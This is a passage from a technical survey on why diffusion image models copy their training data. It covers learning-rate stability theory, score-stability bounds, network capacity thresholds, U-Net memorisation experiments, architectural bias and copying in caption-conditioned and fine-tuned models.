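The Gaussian data are also an especially easy case, because the whole true score is in the fast group. In more complicated data, parts of the true score may be as slow to learn as the corrections for individual examples. This is consistent with the grammar experiments of Favero and colleagues, in which networks trained on too few strings learned the rules for neighbouring characters but began to copy before learning the rules for the whole string.

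It is unclear whether early stopping and a ridge penalty are interchangeable in deep networks, because Urfin and colleagues tested the ridge penalty only in the random-features model and early stopping only in U-Nets.

The clearest mismatch between theory and experiment is in the effect of the learning rate. In the theory, training time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate should halve the number of steps before copying begins. When Marion and Wu raised the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0004, copying started after fewer steps, but the reduction was smaller than the theory predicts. The higher rates also gave better fidelity before copying began, which a theory based on very small steps cannot explain.

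## Large learning rates

The theory of early stopping assumes that training takes very small steps. Large steps keep the parameters out of regions where the loss curves sharply. Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025) argue in *Taking a Big Step* that the empirical score lies in such a region at low noise, so a network trained with a large enough learning rate cannot converge to it.

### The stability limit

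Gradient descent moves each parameter downhill by the learning rate η times the slope of the loss. Suppose the loss for a single parameter θ is ½λθ², which has its minimum at zero and curvature λ. The slope is λθ, so each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. The distance to the minimum shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ to be below 2/η. Above that limit, every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side.

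With η = 0.1 the limit is 20. A run that starts 0.001 from the minimum then behaves as follows.

| Curvature λ | Factor per step | Distance after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.000000001 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.0001 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 0.007 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 3.3 |

With many parameters, the limit applies to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

On this simple loss, a run with a learning rate above the limit keeps diverging. A neural network's loss has many minima with different curvatures, so the parameters can leave a sharp minimum and settle at a flatter one. The random-features network of Bonnaire and colleagues has a loss with the same curvature everywhere, so there is no flatter minimum to move to, and too large a learning rate only makes training diverge.

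### Why the empirical score needs sharp curvature

Wu and colleagues study one-dimensional data, one noise level at a time, using a network with one hidden layer of p ReLU units. Each unit's output is zero on one side of a point, called its kink, and linear on the other. The network's slope can therefore change only at kinks, and a sharp change needs large output weights.

At low noise, the empirical score's sharp steps between training points require many such changes. With training points at +1 and −1 and σ = 0.1, the score's slope is −100 at the training points and about +9,900 midway between them.

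Large output weights make the loss sharply curved, because a small shift in the kink of a unit with a large output weight changes the network's output at every point on the unit's active side, and so changes the loss a lot. Wu and colleagues define V as the total change of slope, with changes near the centre of the data weighted more heavily. They prove that when the loss is low enough, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least about 4V/p.

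Their version of gradient descent multiplies the learning rate by the width p, so the stability limit is 2/(pη). Combining the two gives

V ≤ 1/(2η), approximately

A network with a low loss must also have

V ≥ m N²Δ / (2,048 σ²)

where m is the factor by which noising has shrunk the signal and Δ is the smallest gap between two training points. Both inequalities can hold only if η is small. The theorem leaves some room for the approximation: if η is above 4,096σ²/(mN²Δ) and σ is small enough for the given training set, no stable minimum comes arbitrarily close to the empirical score.

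The theorem assumes that training adjusts the output weights and the kinks, and that the weights into the hidden layer stay fixed at +1 or −1. A minimum is "stable" if SGD started close to it stays close on average when the loss is replaced by its quadratic approximation around that minimum.

### How far the theorem keeps the network away

The theorem also gives a lower bound on the squared difference between the learned and empirical scores, averaged over noised training points. This bound is proportional to 1/(A⁴σ⁴), where A is the largest output weight allowed. Wu and colleagues let A grow like 1/σ⁶ so that the network could represent the empirical score, whether or not training found it. The lower bound then shrinks like σ²⁰ as σ decreases.

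For 20 training points spaced evenly over an interval of length 4, the conditions in the proof hold when σ is below about 0.0027, roughly an eightieth of the gap between points. At that noise level, a learning rate of 0.0004 is large enough for the theorem to apply. But the theorem guarantees a squared difference of only about 10⁻⁷¹ between the learned and empirical scores, while the squared empirical score near a training point is typically about 10⁵. To prevent copying, the difference between the scores has to grow about as fast as 1/σ². The theorem therefore rules out an exact fit to the empirical score, but the model could still fit it closely enough to copy training points.

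Near-duplicates weaken the result further, because Δ is the smallest gap in the training set. The required learning rate grows without limit as two examples become more alike, and duplicates are the images that models copy most.

The learning rate may vary during training as long as it never falls below some positive minimum, which replaces η. The theorem gives almost no protection under the many training schedules that lower the rate to nearly zero at the end.

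*A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (2026) offers a different explanation, that larger steps add more noise to training and the noise discourages memorisation. Wu and colleagues' proof doesn't depend on gradient noise, since it also covers plain gradient descent on the exact loss, which has none. Both mechanisms could operate in the same run.

### Experiments on Gaussian data

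Wu and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on 20 points from a standard Gaussian, in one and ten dimensions. They trained all the weights at learning rates from 0.01 to 0.5, and trained for longer at the smaller rates to make the runs comparable. Over 30 repetitions, larger learning rates left the network further from the empirical score. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the end of training was also smaller at larger learning rates, as the theory predicts.

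One of the two noise levels was σ = 0.57, dozens of times the typical smallest gap between 20 such points. The effect therefore appears at much higher noise than the theorem covers, and the difference between the two scores is large enough to see in a plot. These experiments support the mechanism more strongly than one would expect from the theorem's constants.

A full diffusion model was then trained on 10 points from a Gaussian in the plane. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a million passes through the data, its samples clustered around the training points. With a rate of 2 and 20,000 passes, the samples spread out and resembled the true distribution.

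The target was easy, however. As the learning rate rose, the samples approached those of a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the training set. A high learning rate limits how much the score's slope can change. In the extreme case the score is a straight line, which always generates a Gaussian. This is correct for Gaussian data, but for photographs it would produce a blur. Wu and colleagues say that their results do not guarantee better samples at larger rates.

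A third experiment kept the learning rate at 0.5 and raised the dimension from 2 to 1,000. The samples became less like the training points, which the paper attributes to the larger gaps between points in high dimension. The network's width and the number of training passes stayed the same, so it may have had more trouble fitting the empirical score for other reasons too.

### Learning rates and batch sizes on CIFAR-10

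Marion and Wu, two of the researchers who proved the theorem, later tested its predictions on images. The learning rate in their CIFAR-10 runs ranged from 0.00001 to 0.0004, close to the limit above which training diverged. They measured fidelity by the lowest sliced Wasserstein distance that each network reached before its training and held-out losses separated.

The higher learning rates improved fidelity but did not prevent memorisation, and the learning rate made little difference once memorisation had begun. The benefit therefore came during training, while the theorem concerns only the point where training settles.

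Several differences between the experiment and the theorem could explain this. Marion and Wu used Adam, and a direction that is too sharp for SGD may be stable with Adam's rescaled steps. The theorem also requires very low noise, and copying may not depend much on what a network learns there. For example, in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, a network trained on 1,000 images had a score far from the empirical score, yet 92.2 per cent of its samples were copies under the ratio test. In the network's output at individual noise levels, copying peaked at about 26 per cent for σ between 1.1 and 5.3 and was almost absent at very small σ. Swapping in a different network at small σ hardly changed the memorised fraction of the finished samples, but a swap at intermediate noise reversed the result.

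A network can therefore fit the empirical score poorly at low noise, as the stability argument predicts, and still copy training data because of what it learned at higher noise.

The stability limit may still explain the better fidelity. At any stage of training, parameters cannot stay for long in a region sharper than the limit, so a high learning rate could favour smoother scores well before the network converges. Marion and Wu link their results to the "edge of stability", where the curvature stays close to the limit while the loss keeps falling. They call for a theory of how the learning rate acts during training, which does not yet exist for score matching.

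Small batches gave better fidelity in the same experiments, and this effect also appeared during training. Theory for SGD predicts that small batches lead to flatter minima, but that prediction, too, is about the end of training.

Once copying had begun, the memorised fraction rose at essentially the same rate per pass through the data for every batch size. This surprised Marion and Wu, who expected smaller batches to slow memorisation because they make the gradient noisier. The result suggests that gradient noise is not the main protection against memorisation, at least with Adam.

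### How much one example changes the score

Farghly, Rebeschini and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Regularisation in Diffusion Models*, take a more general approach to the training algorithm. They train on a dataset, replace one example with a fresh one, and train again. They compare the two learned scores at noised versions of the fresh example, which only the second network has seen. The root-mean-square difference, averaged over datasets and noise levels, is the algorithm's "score stability" ε.

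Replacing one training example can change the empirical score far more at low noise than at high noise. At low noise, the score near an example points to that example if it is in the training set, and otherwise to the nearest training point. If that nearest point is at distance 1 and σ = 0.1, the two scores differ by about 100. At σ = 10 with 1,000 training points, replacing one example with another a similar distance away changes the score by only about 0.00001.

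Farghly and colleagues prove that

| √(expected held-out loss) − √(expected training loss) | ≤ ε

An algorithm that depends little on any single example therefore has a small gap between its two losses. This holds for any network. However, ε is an average, so a model with a small ε could still copy a few unusual images. Farghly and colleagues leave bounds on memorisation itself to future work.

The first bound on ε applies to an algorithm that finds the exact minimum of the training loss. It is small only if N is much larger than about σ^(−D), where σ is the lowest noise level used and D is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie. For D = 20 and σ = 0.1 this is 10²⁰ examples, so the bound is of little use for image models. Taking coarse sampling steps improves the guarantee, because the sampler never uses the score at the lowest noise levels, but it also makes the sampling less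 accurate.

The next bound is for SGD with weight decay, a cap on the size of each gradient, and a learning rate of at most η₀/k at step k. After K steps with B images each, ε² is at most proportional to

B K^(a/(a+1)) / N

where a is η₀ times a constant that depends on the network. For large a this is close to BK/N, the number of passes through the training set. It agrees with the finding that larger training sets delay memorisation. As an upper limit, though, it can't predict when copying starts.

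In this bound, a larger learning rate makes ε² grow faster with the number of steps because each example can change the parameters more. This is the opposite of what Wu and colleagues' argument suggests, but the bound does not account for sharp minima.

Farghly and colleagues replace the gradient noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance and obtain a bound that stops growing with the number of steps, because the noise makes two runs on slightly different datasets drift back towards each other. The bound's limit increases exponentially as the learning rate falls, or as the gradient becomes less noisy because each image is paired with more noise vectors per step. A larger learning rate therefore lowers the limit, but only below a maximum rate and if the noise reaches every direction that affects the learned score. This exponential limit can also be far too large to be informative.

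Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models*, looked for quantities that track the gap between held-out and training loss. They trained networks with Adam on photographs of butterflies and flowers, at various learning rates and batch sizes. The gap correlated very well with the batch size times the average squared gradient over the last 200 steps, and it also correlated with how widely the parameters moved late in training. On handwritten digits, the correlation was good for most settings but less regular. The correlation is related to how low the training loss has become, so part of it may reflect only that some runs had progressed further in training.

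The theoretical bound for a noisy variant of SGD was larger than the measured gap, even on a simple four-dimensional dataset. These quantities can help compare runs, but none of them guarantees that a model doesn't copy its training data.

### Choosing a learning rate and batch size

A practitioner can reasonably use a fairly small batch and the highest learning rate at which training is stable, because both improved fidelity before memorisation on CIFAR-10. The evidence comes from one small dataset and one type of network. Marion and Wu generated samples from a running average of the parameters, which removes much of the noise that large steps and small batches add. Without averaging, the same settings might give worse samples.

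Small batches slow training, because going from 128 images to 16 takes eight times as many steps for the same number of passes over the data, and modern hardware often processes the larger batch almost as quickly.

Early stopping is needed at every learning rate. A model trained at a higher rate starts copying its training data sooner, so a stopping point found at a low rate is too late for a high one. The held-out loss has to be measured again after any change of rate. This includes a scheduled decrease late in training, when the smaller steps can settle in sharp minima that the earlier, larger steps could not.

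## Limiting the number of parameters

Early stopping and large learning rates keep a network that could represent the empirical score of its training set from learning it. An under-parameterised network cannot represent that score, so it cannot learn it however long it trains. But it may also be too small to represent the true score.

### The closest score a small network can reach

The training loss equals the average squared distance between the network's score and the empirical score, plus a constant, so a small network trained to convergence learns the closest score it can represent. Reproducing the empirical score's sharp steps at low noise takes many parameters, so the learned score is usually smoother than the empirical one.

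The smallest useful network can only multiply its input by one number at each noise level. With training points at +1 and −1 and the variance exploding process, the best multiplier is −1/(1 + σ²). If the two points came from a standard Gaussian, the network's output is the true score, so its samples are new and correctly distributed.

The same two points could have come from two narrow clusters around +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The network would learn the same score and generate the same Gaussian, but only 29 per cent of its samples would lie within 0.3 of a cluster centre, compared with almost all samples from the true distribution. Limiting the number of parameters makes the network generate new samples in both cases, but those samples follow the true distribution only if the true score is simple enough for the network to represent.

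A network that represents the empirical score needs more parameters as the training set grows, because it must store the training examples in some form to point to the right one late in generation. The true score doesn't depend on the number of training examples, N. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* proves a version of this, in which the network size needed for the empirical score grows with N while the true score has a compact representation. With enough data, some network sizes should therefore be large enough for the true score but too small for the empirical one.

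### When storing examples beats learning the distribution

A network too small to memorise the whole training set could still use its parameters to memorise part of it. In *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) work out when such partial memorisation would give a lower training loss than learning the true distribution.

The data come from K well-separated Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, each with variance v in every coordinate. The models have the exact form of a denoiser for a mixture of M Gaussians, and training adjusts the M centres and one shared variance. A model with M = K can represent the true distribution. If M equals the number of training points N, the model can place a centre on every training point and set the variance to zero, which gives the empirical score.

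They compare two candidate solutions by their excess loss, meaning the squared error in predicting the clean example beyond that of the empirical solution. Let ψ be the squared signal divided by the noise variance, m²/σ². At low enough noise and high dimension, the excess losses are approximately:

generalising model: dv / (1 + ψv)

model that stores M training points: C (1 − M/N) dv, with C between 1 and 2

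The generalising model can identify the cluster a noisy point came from, but not the training point. Its excess loss is the remaining uncertainty about a Gaussian point given a noisy version of it. The partly memorising model makes almost no error on the M points it has stored. For each of the others, it returns a stored point from the same cluster, or an average of several. The squared distance is about 2dv between two independent points in a cluster and about dv between a point and the cluster's centre, which explains the range of C.

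With N = 200, d = 50, v = 1 and ψ = 6.7, the generalising model has an excess loss of 6.5. Taking C = 2, a model that stores 100 points has an excess loss of 50, one that stores 180 has 10, and one that stores 190 has 5. The losses cross at about 187 stored points. In general the crossing at a single noise level is at

M* = N · (1 − 1 / (C(1 + ψv)))

For a loss averaged over noise levels, the fraction 1/(1 + ψv) becomes a weighted average. In either case M* is proportional to N.

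Buchanan and colleagues propose that a trained model copies when its size exceeds M*. To test this, they trained models of 20 sizes in each of 64 settings, with N from 50 to 200, d from 30 to 60 and K from 3 to 12. They counted a model as memorising if at least half of its samples were copies under the ratio test. In every setting, models switched from generalising to copying at about M = 0.8N as their size increased. With the fitted loss weighting, the predicted sizes, expressed as fractions of N, had a mean squared error below 0.0002, so they were typically off by less than 3 centres for N = 200.

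This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because Buchanan and colleagues got the value 0.8 by choosing the weighting of noise levels that made the predictions best fit the experiments. Since v was 1 in every setting, any given weighting yields the same fraction M*/N for all of them, so the fit set only one number. The weighting used in training emphasises low noise so heavily that the formula would place the crossing above 0.99N. The experiments do support the prediction that the critical size is proportional to N and doesn't depend on d or K.

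The experiments also show how wide the gap can be between a model that is too small and one that is too large. With 12 clusters and 200 training points, 12 centres are enough for the true distribution, and copying takes over at about 160. Although the models started training with their centres on training points and almost no variance, those below the critical size moved away from this solution. A second set of experiments, on coloured pictures of clothing built from a few templates, showed the same kind of change to copying.

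The held-out loss can also give little sign of copying when a model partly memorises its data. A model that stores 20 of 200 training points has a training loss only about 10 per cent below its held-out loss, yet all its samples are copies. Training should not normally end at such a solution, since learning the clusters gives a much lower loss. Duplicates could change this, because a centre placed on an image that occurs a hundred times reduces the loss a hundred times as much as one placed on an image that occurs once. A model far too small to store its whole training set can then still reduce its loss by storing the most repeated images. Buchanan and colleagues leave duplicated data to future work.

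### The threshold in a random-features network

George, Veiga and Macris (2025), in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, find a similar threshold in the random-features network that Bonnaire and colleagues later used to study early stopping. For high-dimensional Gaussian data, they calculate how the training and test errors of the exact minimiser depend on the number of features p. At low noise, the test error is small when p is well below N and rises rapidly when p is close to N. Beyond that point, the network approximates the empirical score.

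The threshold is at N because fitting the empirical score at low noise requires reproducing all N training points. Near training point xₙ, the score is −(x − m(t)xₙ)/σ²(t). The part that depends on x is linear and needs few features. The rest is a lookup table that returns the d coordinates of the right training point. For each coordinate, the network must reproduce N unrelated numbers with p weights, so an exact fit generally needs p ≥ N. With fewer features, least squares can reproduce about a fraction p/N of the table.

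For example, take 2,000 training points in 100 dimensions, which contain 200,000 numbers.

| Features p | Trained weights | What the network can represent at low noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | Only part of the true score, because its output covers at most 50 of the 100 directions |
| 500 | 50,000 | Approximately the true score, and about a quarter of the lookup table |
| 2,000 | 200,000 | The threshold, with as many weights as there are numbers in the training set |
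| 8,000 | 800,000 | The whole lookup table |

At the threshold, the number of trained weights equals the number of coordinates in the training set. In Buchanan and colleagues' experiments, the models began to copy when their centres held about 80 per cent as many numbers as the training set. The two theories therefore give nearly the same model size at which copying begins, although they use different data and models.

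George and colleagues checked the threshold by starting the sampler from slightly noised training points and counting how many samples returned to a training point. None did when p was below N, but many did when p was above N and each training example had 50 noise vectors. Using more noise vectors increased copying when p was above N but improved the score when p was below N. Longer training draws more noise vectors, so a practical advantage of a small network is that it can be trained for longer without harm. Some overfitting remains when p is below N, as Bonnaire and colleagues note, but not enough to reproduce the training data.

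Capacity can also be limited without reducing the number of features. For data confined to a low-dimensional flat surface, *Denoising Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) limits the rank of a random-features network's output, which is the number of independent directions in which the output can vary.

### How many images a U-Net can copy

Researchers were studying capacity in real networks before these theories existed. In 2023, Yoon, Choi and colleagues argued from experiments in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize* that memorisation and generalisation exclude each other. This holds for whole models in the sense that a sampler that only copies training examples cannot produce anything new. But a model that fails to memorise may also fail to generalise, as the example with two narrow clusters shows.

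Later that year, *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* measured the largest training set size at which at least 90 per cent of a network's samples were copies under the ratio test. The networks were U-Nets trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 for ten times the usual number of passes. For the default network, this size was about 1,000 images. Increasing the width from 128 to 320 channels raised it to about 5,000. Increasing the depth from 2 to 6 blocks at each resolution also raised it, but with 12 blocks it was only between 1,000 and 2,000.

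The parameter count of a U-Net grows with the square of its width, and the default network has about 35 million parameters. Dividing the number of parameters by the number of pixel values in the copied set roughly measures how efficiently each network stored its training data.

| Network | Parameters | Images copied | Parameters per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 channels, 2 blocks | About 35 million | About 1,000 | 11 |
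| 320 channels, 2 blocks | 219 million | About 5,000 | 14 |
| 128 channels, 12 blocks | 138 million | 1,000 to 2,000 | 22 to 45 |

In both theories, the threshold is about one parameter per stored number, so these networks stored their data much less efficiently than the theories predict. The results at different resolutions fit the storage argument better. Shrinking the images from 32 × 32 to 16 × 16 pixels raised how many images the network could copy from about 1,000 to slightly over 4,000, which is about 3 million pixel values in each case. At 8 × 8 pixels, however, the network copied about 8,000 images, only half as many pixel values.

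However, these figures depend on training as well as capacity. The extra blocks in the deep network are residual and can leave their input unchanged, so a network with 12 blocks can represent anything that a similar one with 6 blocks can. The drop at 12 blocks must therefore come from training. The random-label experiments in the same paper also suggest that training matters. When models were trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with uninformative labels, more than 65 per cent of the images they generated were copies. The limit of about 1,000 images is therefore partly due to training.

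The same problem affects other evidence for a capacity limit. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, shows that when a fixed network is trained on more and more data, its training loss rises and it stops copying. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) finds, on both CIFAR-10 and photographs of churches, that larger U-Nets need more training data before they stop copying and generate new samples. Both results fit the capacity theory, but a network that could eventually copy the larger sets might also produce them if its training ended too soon.

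### Larger networks copy sooner

Experiments that follow networks during training separate the two effects better. Baptista and colleagues trained U-Nets with between about 10,000 and 10 million parameters on their two images of squares. Every 1,000 steps they generated 100 samples, rounded each pixel to black or white, and counted exact matches with the training images. Every network eventually produced only copies, and the larger ones did so after fewer steps. The results were similar when they added six more images.

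None of these networks was clearly under-parameterised. The smallest has slightly more parameters than the 8,192 pixel values in the two training images, and a few numbers are enough to describe a square. The experiment therefore shows that network size affects the speed of copying even when every network has enough capacity.

Their experiment with 20 points in the plane is harder to interpret. They trained networks of width 8, 32 and 128, with 508, 5,068 and 69,388 parameters, for 200,000 passes each. Wider networks produced more samples within 0.1 of a training point. Even the smallest network had 12 times as many parameters as the training set had coordinates, but it also had to represent the score at every noise level. Since training length was fixed, the narrow networks may have produced fewer such samples either because they lacked capacity or because they needed more training.

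Bonnaire and colleagues measured how the speed depends on width. They trained U-Nets with 16, 32 and 64 base channels on faces, and found that both the generalisation time τ_gen and the memorisation time τ_mem were inversely proportional to width. For 1,024 faces, this gives approximately:

| Base channels | Parameters | τ_gen (steps) | τ_mem (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 million | 200,000 | 614,000 |
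| 32 | 4 million | 100,000 | 307,000 |
| 64 | 16 million | 50,000 | 154,000 |

If a developer trained all three networks for 250,000 steps, only the widest would produce copies. The network with 32 channels would begin to copy 57,000 steps later, so the developer might wrongly conclude that both narrower networks were too small to copy.

Width changes both times by the same factor, so all three networks need at least about 330 faces for a safe window. Longer training raises this minimum, to about 1,000 faces at 3τ_gen and 2,700 at 8τ_gen. Bonnaire and colleagues expect it to stop rising at the capacity threshold, the number of faces above which the network cannot copy even with unlimited training. They did not train long enough to find that threshold, and they say three network sizes are too few to establish how it depends on the number of parameters.

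In the string experiments of Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues, wider networks started producing valid strings slightly later but started copying training strings much sooner. A network of width 4,096 copied more than 95 per cent of the time within 4,000 passes, while one of width 256 barely reached 10 per cent after 100,000. The safe window for early stopping therefore shrank as width increased.

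### The cost in fidelity

Marion and Wu trained U-Nets with 3, 8, 26, 93 and 201 million parameters on CIFAR-10. The larger networks started copying training images sooner, but they also reached better fidelity, measured by the sliced Wasserstein distance, before copying began. The default training set of 2,048 images contains 6.3 million pixel values, about twice the number of parameters in the smallest network.

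Marion and Wu use this result to argue that the ratio of parameters to data does not explain generalisation. Halving the network and doubling the training set change that ratio equally. Both delay copying, but more data improves fidelity and a smaller network reduces it. They also point out that standard networks have enough capacity to memorise, so a lack of parameters can't be the main reason these models produce new images.

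For a given training set, a developer can either train a small network to the end or stop a large one early. The face experiments by Urfin and colleagues support early stopping, at least when a held-out loss is available. A small network is less able to copy but also less accurate on features of the true distribution, whereas a large network has often learned many of those features before it starts to copy.

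A small network is safer if nobody can monitor training, or if someone else may continue training the model later. It also takes less computation to train and run. In the face experiments, doubling the width halved the number of steps to τ_gen but roughly quadrupled the computation per step, so the wider network needed about twice as much computation to reach τ_gen. This saving depends on choosing a network that is below the capacity threshold but large enough to approximate the true score, and no theory gives that size for photographs.

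Another option is to remove parameters after training. *Provable Separations* uses its theory to guide the pruning of a trained diffusion transformer, a network built from attention layers, and reports less copying without a loss of sample quality. Pruning could therefore keep some of the fidelity that a large network gains in training, although this evidence covers only one method on one type of network.

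### Architectural bias is not a low parameter count

A network's design also determines which functions it can represent, whatever its size. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) describes such architectural biases as restricting the network to a smaller class of functions, which generally excludes the exact minimiser of the training loss. The two that matter most for convolutional networks are locality and translation equivariance. Locality means that each output pixel depends only on a window of nearby input pixels. Translation equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output in the same way, which convolutional networks achieve by using the same weights at every position.

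Adding channels to a convolutional layer gives it more parameters, but each output still depends only on nearby inputs, and the layer still applies the same weights at every position. A small fully connected network can combine pixels from opposite corners of an image, which a strictly local network cannot do however many parameters it has.

Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best score that a local and translation-equivariant network can reach, which *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) calls the equivariant local score machine. The derivation is the same as for the empirical score, except that the network sees only a window around each pixel and doesn't know where in the image the window is. Its best prediction is then an average over all training patches that could have produced the window. For pixel i this gives

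sᵢ = −(1/σ²(t)) · (xᵢ − m(t) Σ_P w_P P₀)

The sum runs over every patch P of the window's size, from every position in every training image, and P₀ is the patch's centre pixel. The weights w_P add up to one and are largest for patches that closely match the noisy window. As the noise falls, the weights for each pixel concentrate on one patch. Different pixels can take their patches from different training images, so the generated image is a mosaic of training patches.

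The size of the window affects both novelty and fidelity. Suppose the training set contains two images, one all black and one all white. If the window is a single pixel, each pixel is black or white independently of the others. A 32 × 32 image then has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible results, and nearly all look like static, so samples are unlikely to be copies but are useless. If the window covers the whole image, the network produces only the two training images. Useful mosaics need an intermediate window, wide enough for neighbouring pixels to form plausible parts but narrow enough to allow new combinations.

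*Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* reports that the theory's formula predicts the outputs of trained convolutional diffusion models with high accuracy, once the researchers have calibrated how the window's size changes with the noise level. However, the mosaics are a form of partial copying, because every patch may come from a training image even when no test for whole copies would flag the result.

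Locality can come from the data instead of the architecture. The survey also describes predictions based on the Wiener filter, the linear denoiser with the smallest average squared error. This filter depends only on the covariance of the data, and it relies mostly on nearby pixels because nearby pixels in photographs vary together. It predicts the outputs of trained networks better than recent models built on the exact minimiser. Adding this data-derived locality to Kamb and Ganguli's formula gives the most accurate analytical model so far.

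Even a network with unlimited parameters can have a helpful bias. The survey reports work by Vastola on infinitely wide networks whose features hardly change during training. These networks typically learn distributions that resemble the training set with the gaps between points filled in. Vastola attributes this to the training target, which varies most between training points, where a noisy input could have come from any of several examples.

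Smaller design choices can also affect memorisation. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, replacing the usual positional embedding of the noise level with random Fourier features significantly reduced copying. Removing most of the U-Net's skip connections, which carry detail directly from early layers to late ones, made little difference when the model was trained on 1,000 images.

Architectural bias doesn't prevent ordinary U-Nets from copying. All the U-Nets in the training experiments above were convolutional, and many of them copied. A U-Net shrinks the image in its inner layers, so those layers can combine information from distant parts of the image, and the padding at the edges lets the network infer each pixel's position. Locality and equivariance therefore hold only approximately, and long training on a small dataset can overcome them.

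## Conditional models and fine-tuning on small datasets

Most deployed image generators are conditional, meaning they generate a picture to match a caption, a class label or another image. Conditioning makes copying easier, because the exact solution for a caption uses only the training images with that caption.

### The exact solution for one caption

Baptista and colleagues extend their analysis to scores that depend on a condition y as well as on the noisy image. Let G(y) be the group of training images with caption y. The training loss is lowest when the score for that caption is the empirical score of the group:

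s_N(x, y, t) = −(1/σ²(t)) · (x − m(t) Σₙ wₙ(x, t) xₙ), with the sum over images n in G(y)

The weights have their usual form but add up to one within the group. If only one training image xₙ has the caption, it has all the weight at every noise level, and the score is

−(x − m(t)xₙ)/σ²(t)

An unconditional sampler starts moving toward a single training image only once the noise is low enough, but a sampler given a caption unique to one image does so from the first step.

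The score for a unique caption is also linear in x, so it has none of the sharp steps between training points that small networks cannot represent and that gradient descent learns late. The network still has to learn which image belongs to each caption, but the noising process does not alter captions, so noise never obscures which image a caption belongs to.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*, study the case where every caption is unique. Each caption then identifies its training image, so the network can recover the noise exactly as (x − m(t)xₙ)/σ(t). This allows the training loss to reach zero, which is impossible without captions. They also show that the training loss, weighted towards low noise, limits how far the samples for a training caption can be from noisy copies of its image. A low enough loss therefore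 guarantees copying for those captions.

### Three captioned images

In a toy example, the training set has three images, each reduced to a single number. Images A and B, at −1 and +1, have the caption "cat", and image C, at 3, has the caption "dog". An exact solver runs the variance exploding process down to zero noise.

| Prompt | Point that the exact score pulls towards | Samples |
|---|---|---|
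| No captions in training | Weighted average of A, B and C | A, B or C, a third each |
| "cat" | tanh(x/σ²) | A or B, half each |
| "dog" | 3 at every noise level | Always C |
| "fox" | Undefined | Depends on the network |

At σ = 2 and x = 0.5, the score for "cat" pulls the sample towards 0.12, close to the average of the two cats. The score for "dog" already pulls it towards C.

The training loss never involves the caption "fox", so it doesn't determine the score for that caption. The output for "fox" depends on how smoothly the network's score varies with the caption. Suppose the text encoder, which turns captions into numbers, represents "cat" as 0, "fox" as 0.5 and "dog" as 1. A network whose score changes linearly between the two known captions pulls "fox" samples towards 1.5 + ½ tanh(x/σ²), and they all end at 2, halfway between B and C. A network that switches abruptly from cats to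 the dog at a caption value of 0.4 returns C. Both networks have the same training loss. The first always produces the same new image, and an average of a cat and a dog is unlikely to look like a fox.

### More informative conditions

Kim and Lee found this lack of variety in trained networks. They trained U-Nets to turn thumbnails of celebrity faces into 32 × 32 pictures. With 8 × 8 thumbnails, the samples for a training thumbnail copied the original picture. The samples for an unseen thumbnail were new faces that matched it but were nearly identical to one another. With 2 × 2 thumbnails, the samples varied for both training and unseen thumbnails.

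Kim and Lee explain this with a random-features network on Gaussian data. As the network gets wider, it predicts the average image for an unseen condition more accurately, but its predictions vary less around that average, and in the limit of infinite width they don't vary at all. They call this "malign generalization". A test for copies would not detect it, because the samples are new. The samples lack fidelity because many different faces could match the same thumbnail, and they vary too little to reflect that.

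In the same model, more informative conditions lead to memorisation at smaller widths. A detailed caption therefore makes copying easier, even with the same network and training set. Class labels are much safer because many images share each label.

### Penalising sensitivity to the caption

Because smoothness determines how the model behaves at unseen captions, Baptista and colleagues suggest penalising sharp changes in the score s as the condition y varies. One version would add κ|∂s/∂y|² to the loss, where κ sets the penalty's strength. They leave this to future work, and there seems to be no published test of it.

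A similar and simpler technique is to add Gaussian noise to the caption's vector during training. For small noise, this has roughly the same effect as the penalty. If the noise has variance b², the exact solution gives training image n, with caption vector yₙ, a weight proportional to

exp(−|x − m(t)xₙ|² / 2σ²(t) − |y − yₙ|² / 2b²)

Mishra and Manchester's robot policies use the same kind of weight for similar situations. The score is now defined for every caption, but the samples are still copies of training images. With b = 0.5 in the example, "dog" produces C 79 per cent of the time and one of the cats 21 per cent of the time, while "fox" produces each image a third of the time. As b grows, the caption has less effect and the solution approaches the ordinary empirical score.

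Smoothing over captions therefore can't prevent copying in the exact solution. At best it reduces the problem to the unconditional one, where early stopping and limited capacity are more effective. It also makes the model follow prompts less closely.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 captioned web images and tested whether adding noise to the captions reduced copying. They measured copying by the 95th percentile of the samples' SSCD similarity, which the noise lowered modestly, from 0.638 to 0.560.

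### Why fine-tuning leads to copying

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained network further on a smaller dataset. Because τ_mem grows with the number of training examples, a model trained on a small dataset can reach it within an ordinary training run. Somepalli and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps with batches of 16, or 160 passes through their 10,000 images. The fine-tuned model had a much higher similarity score than the original, so it learned to copy during fine-tuning.

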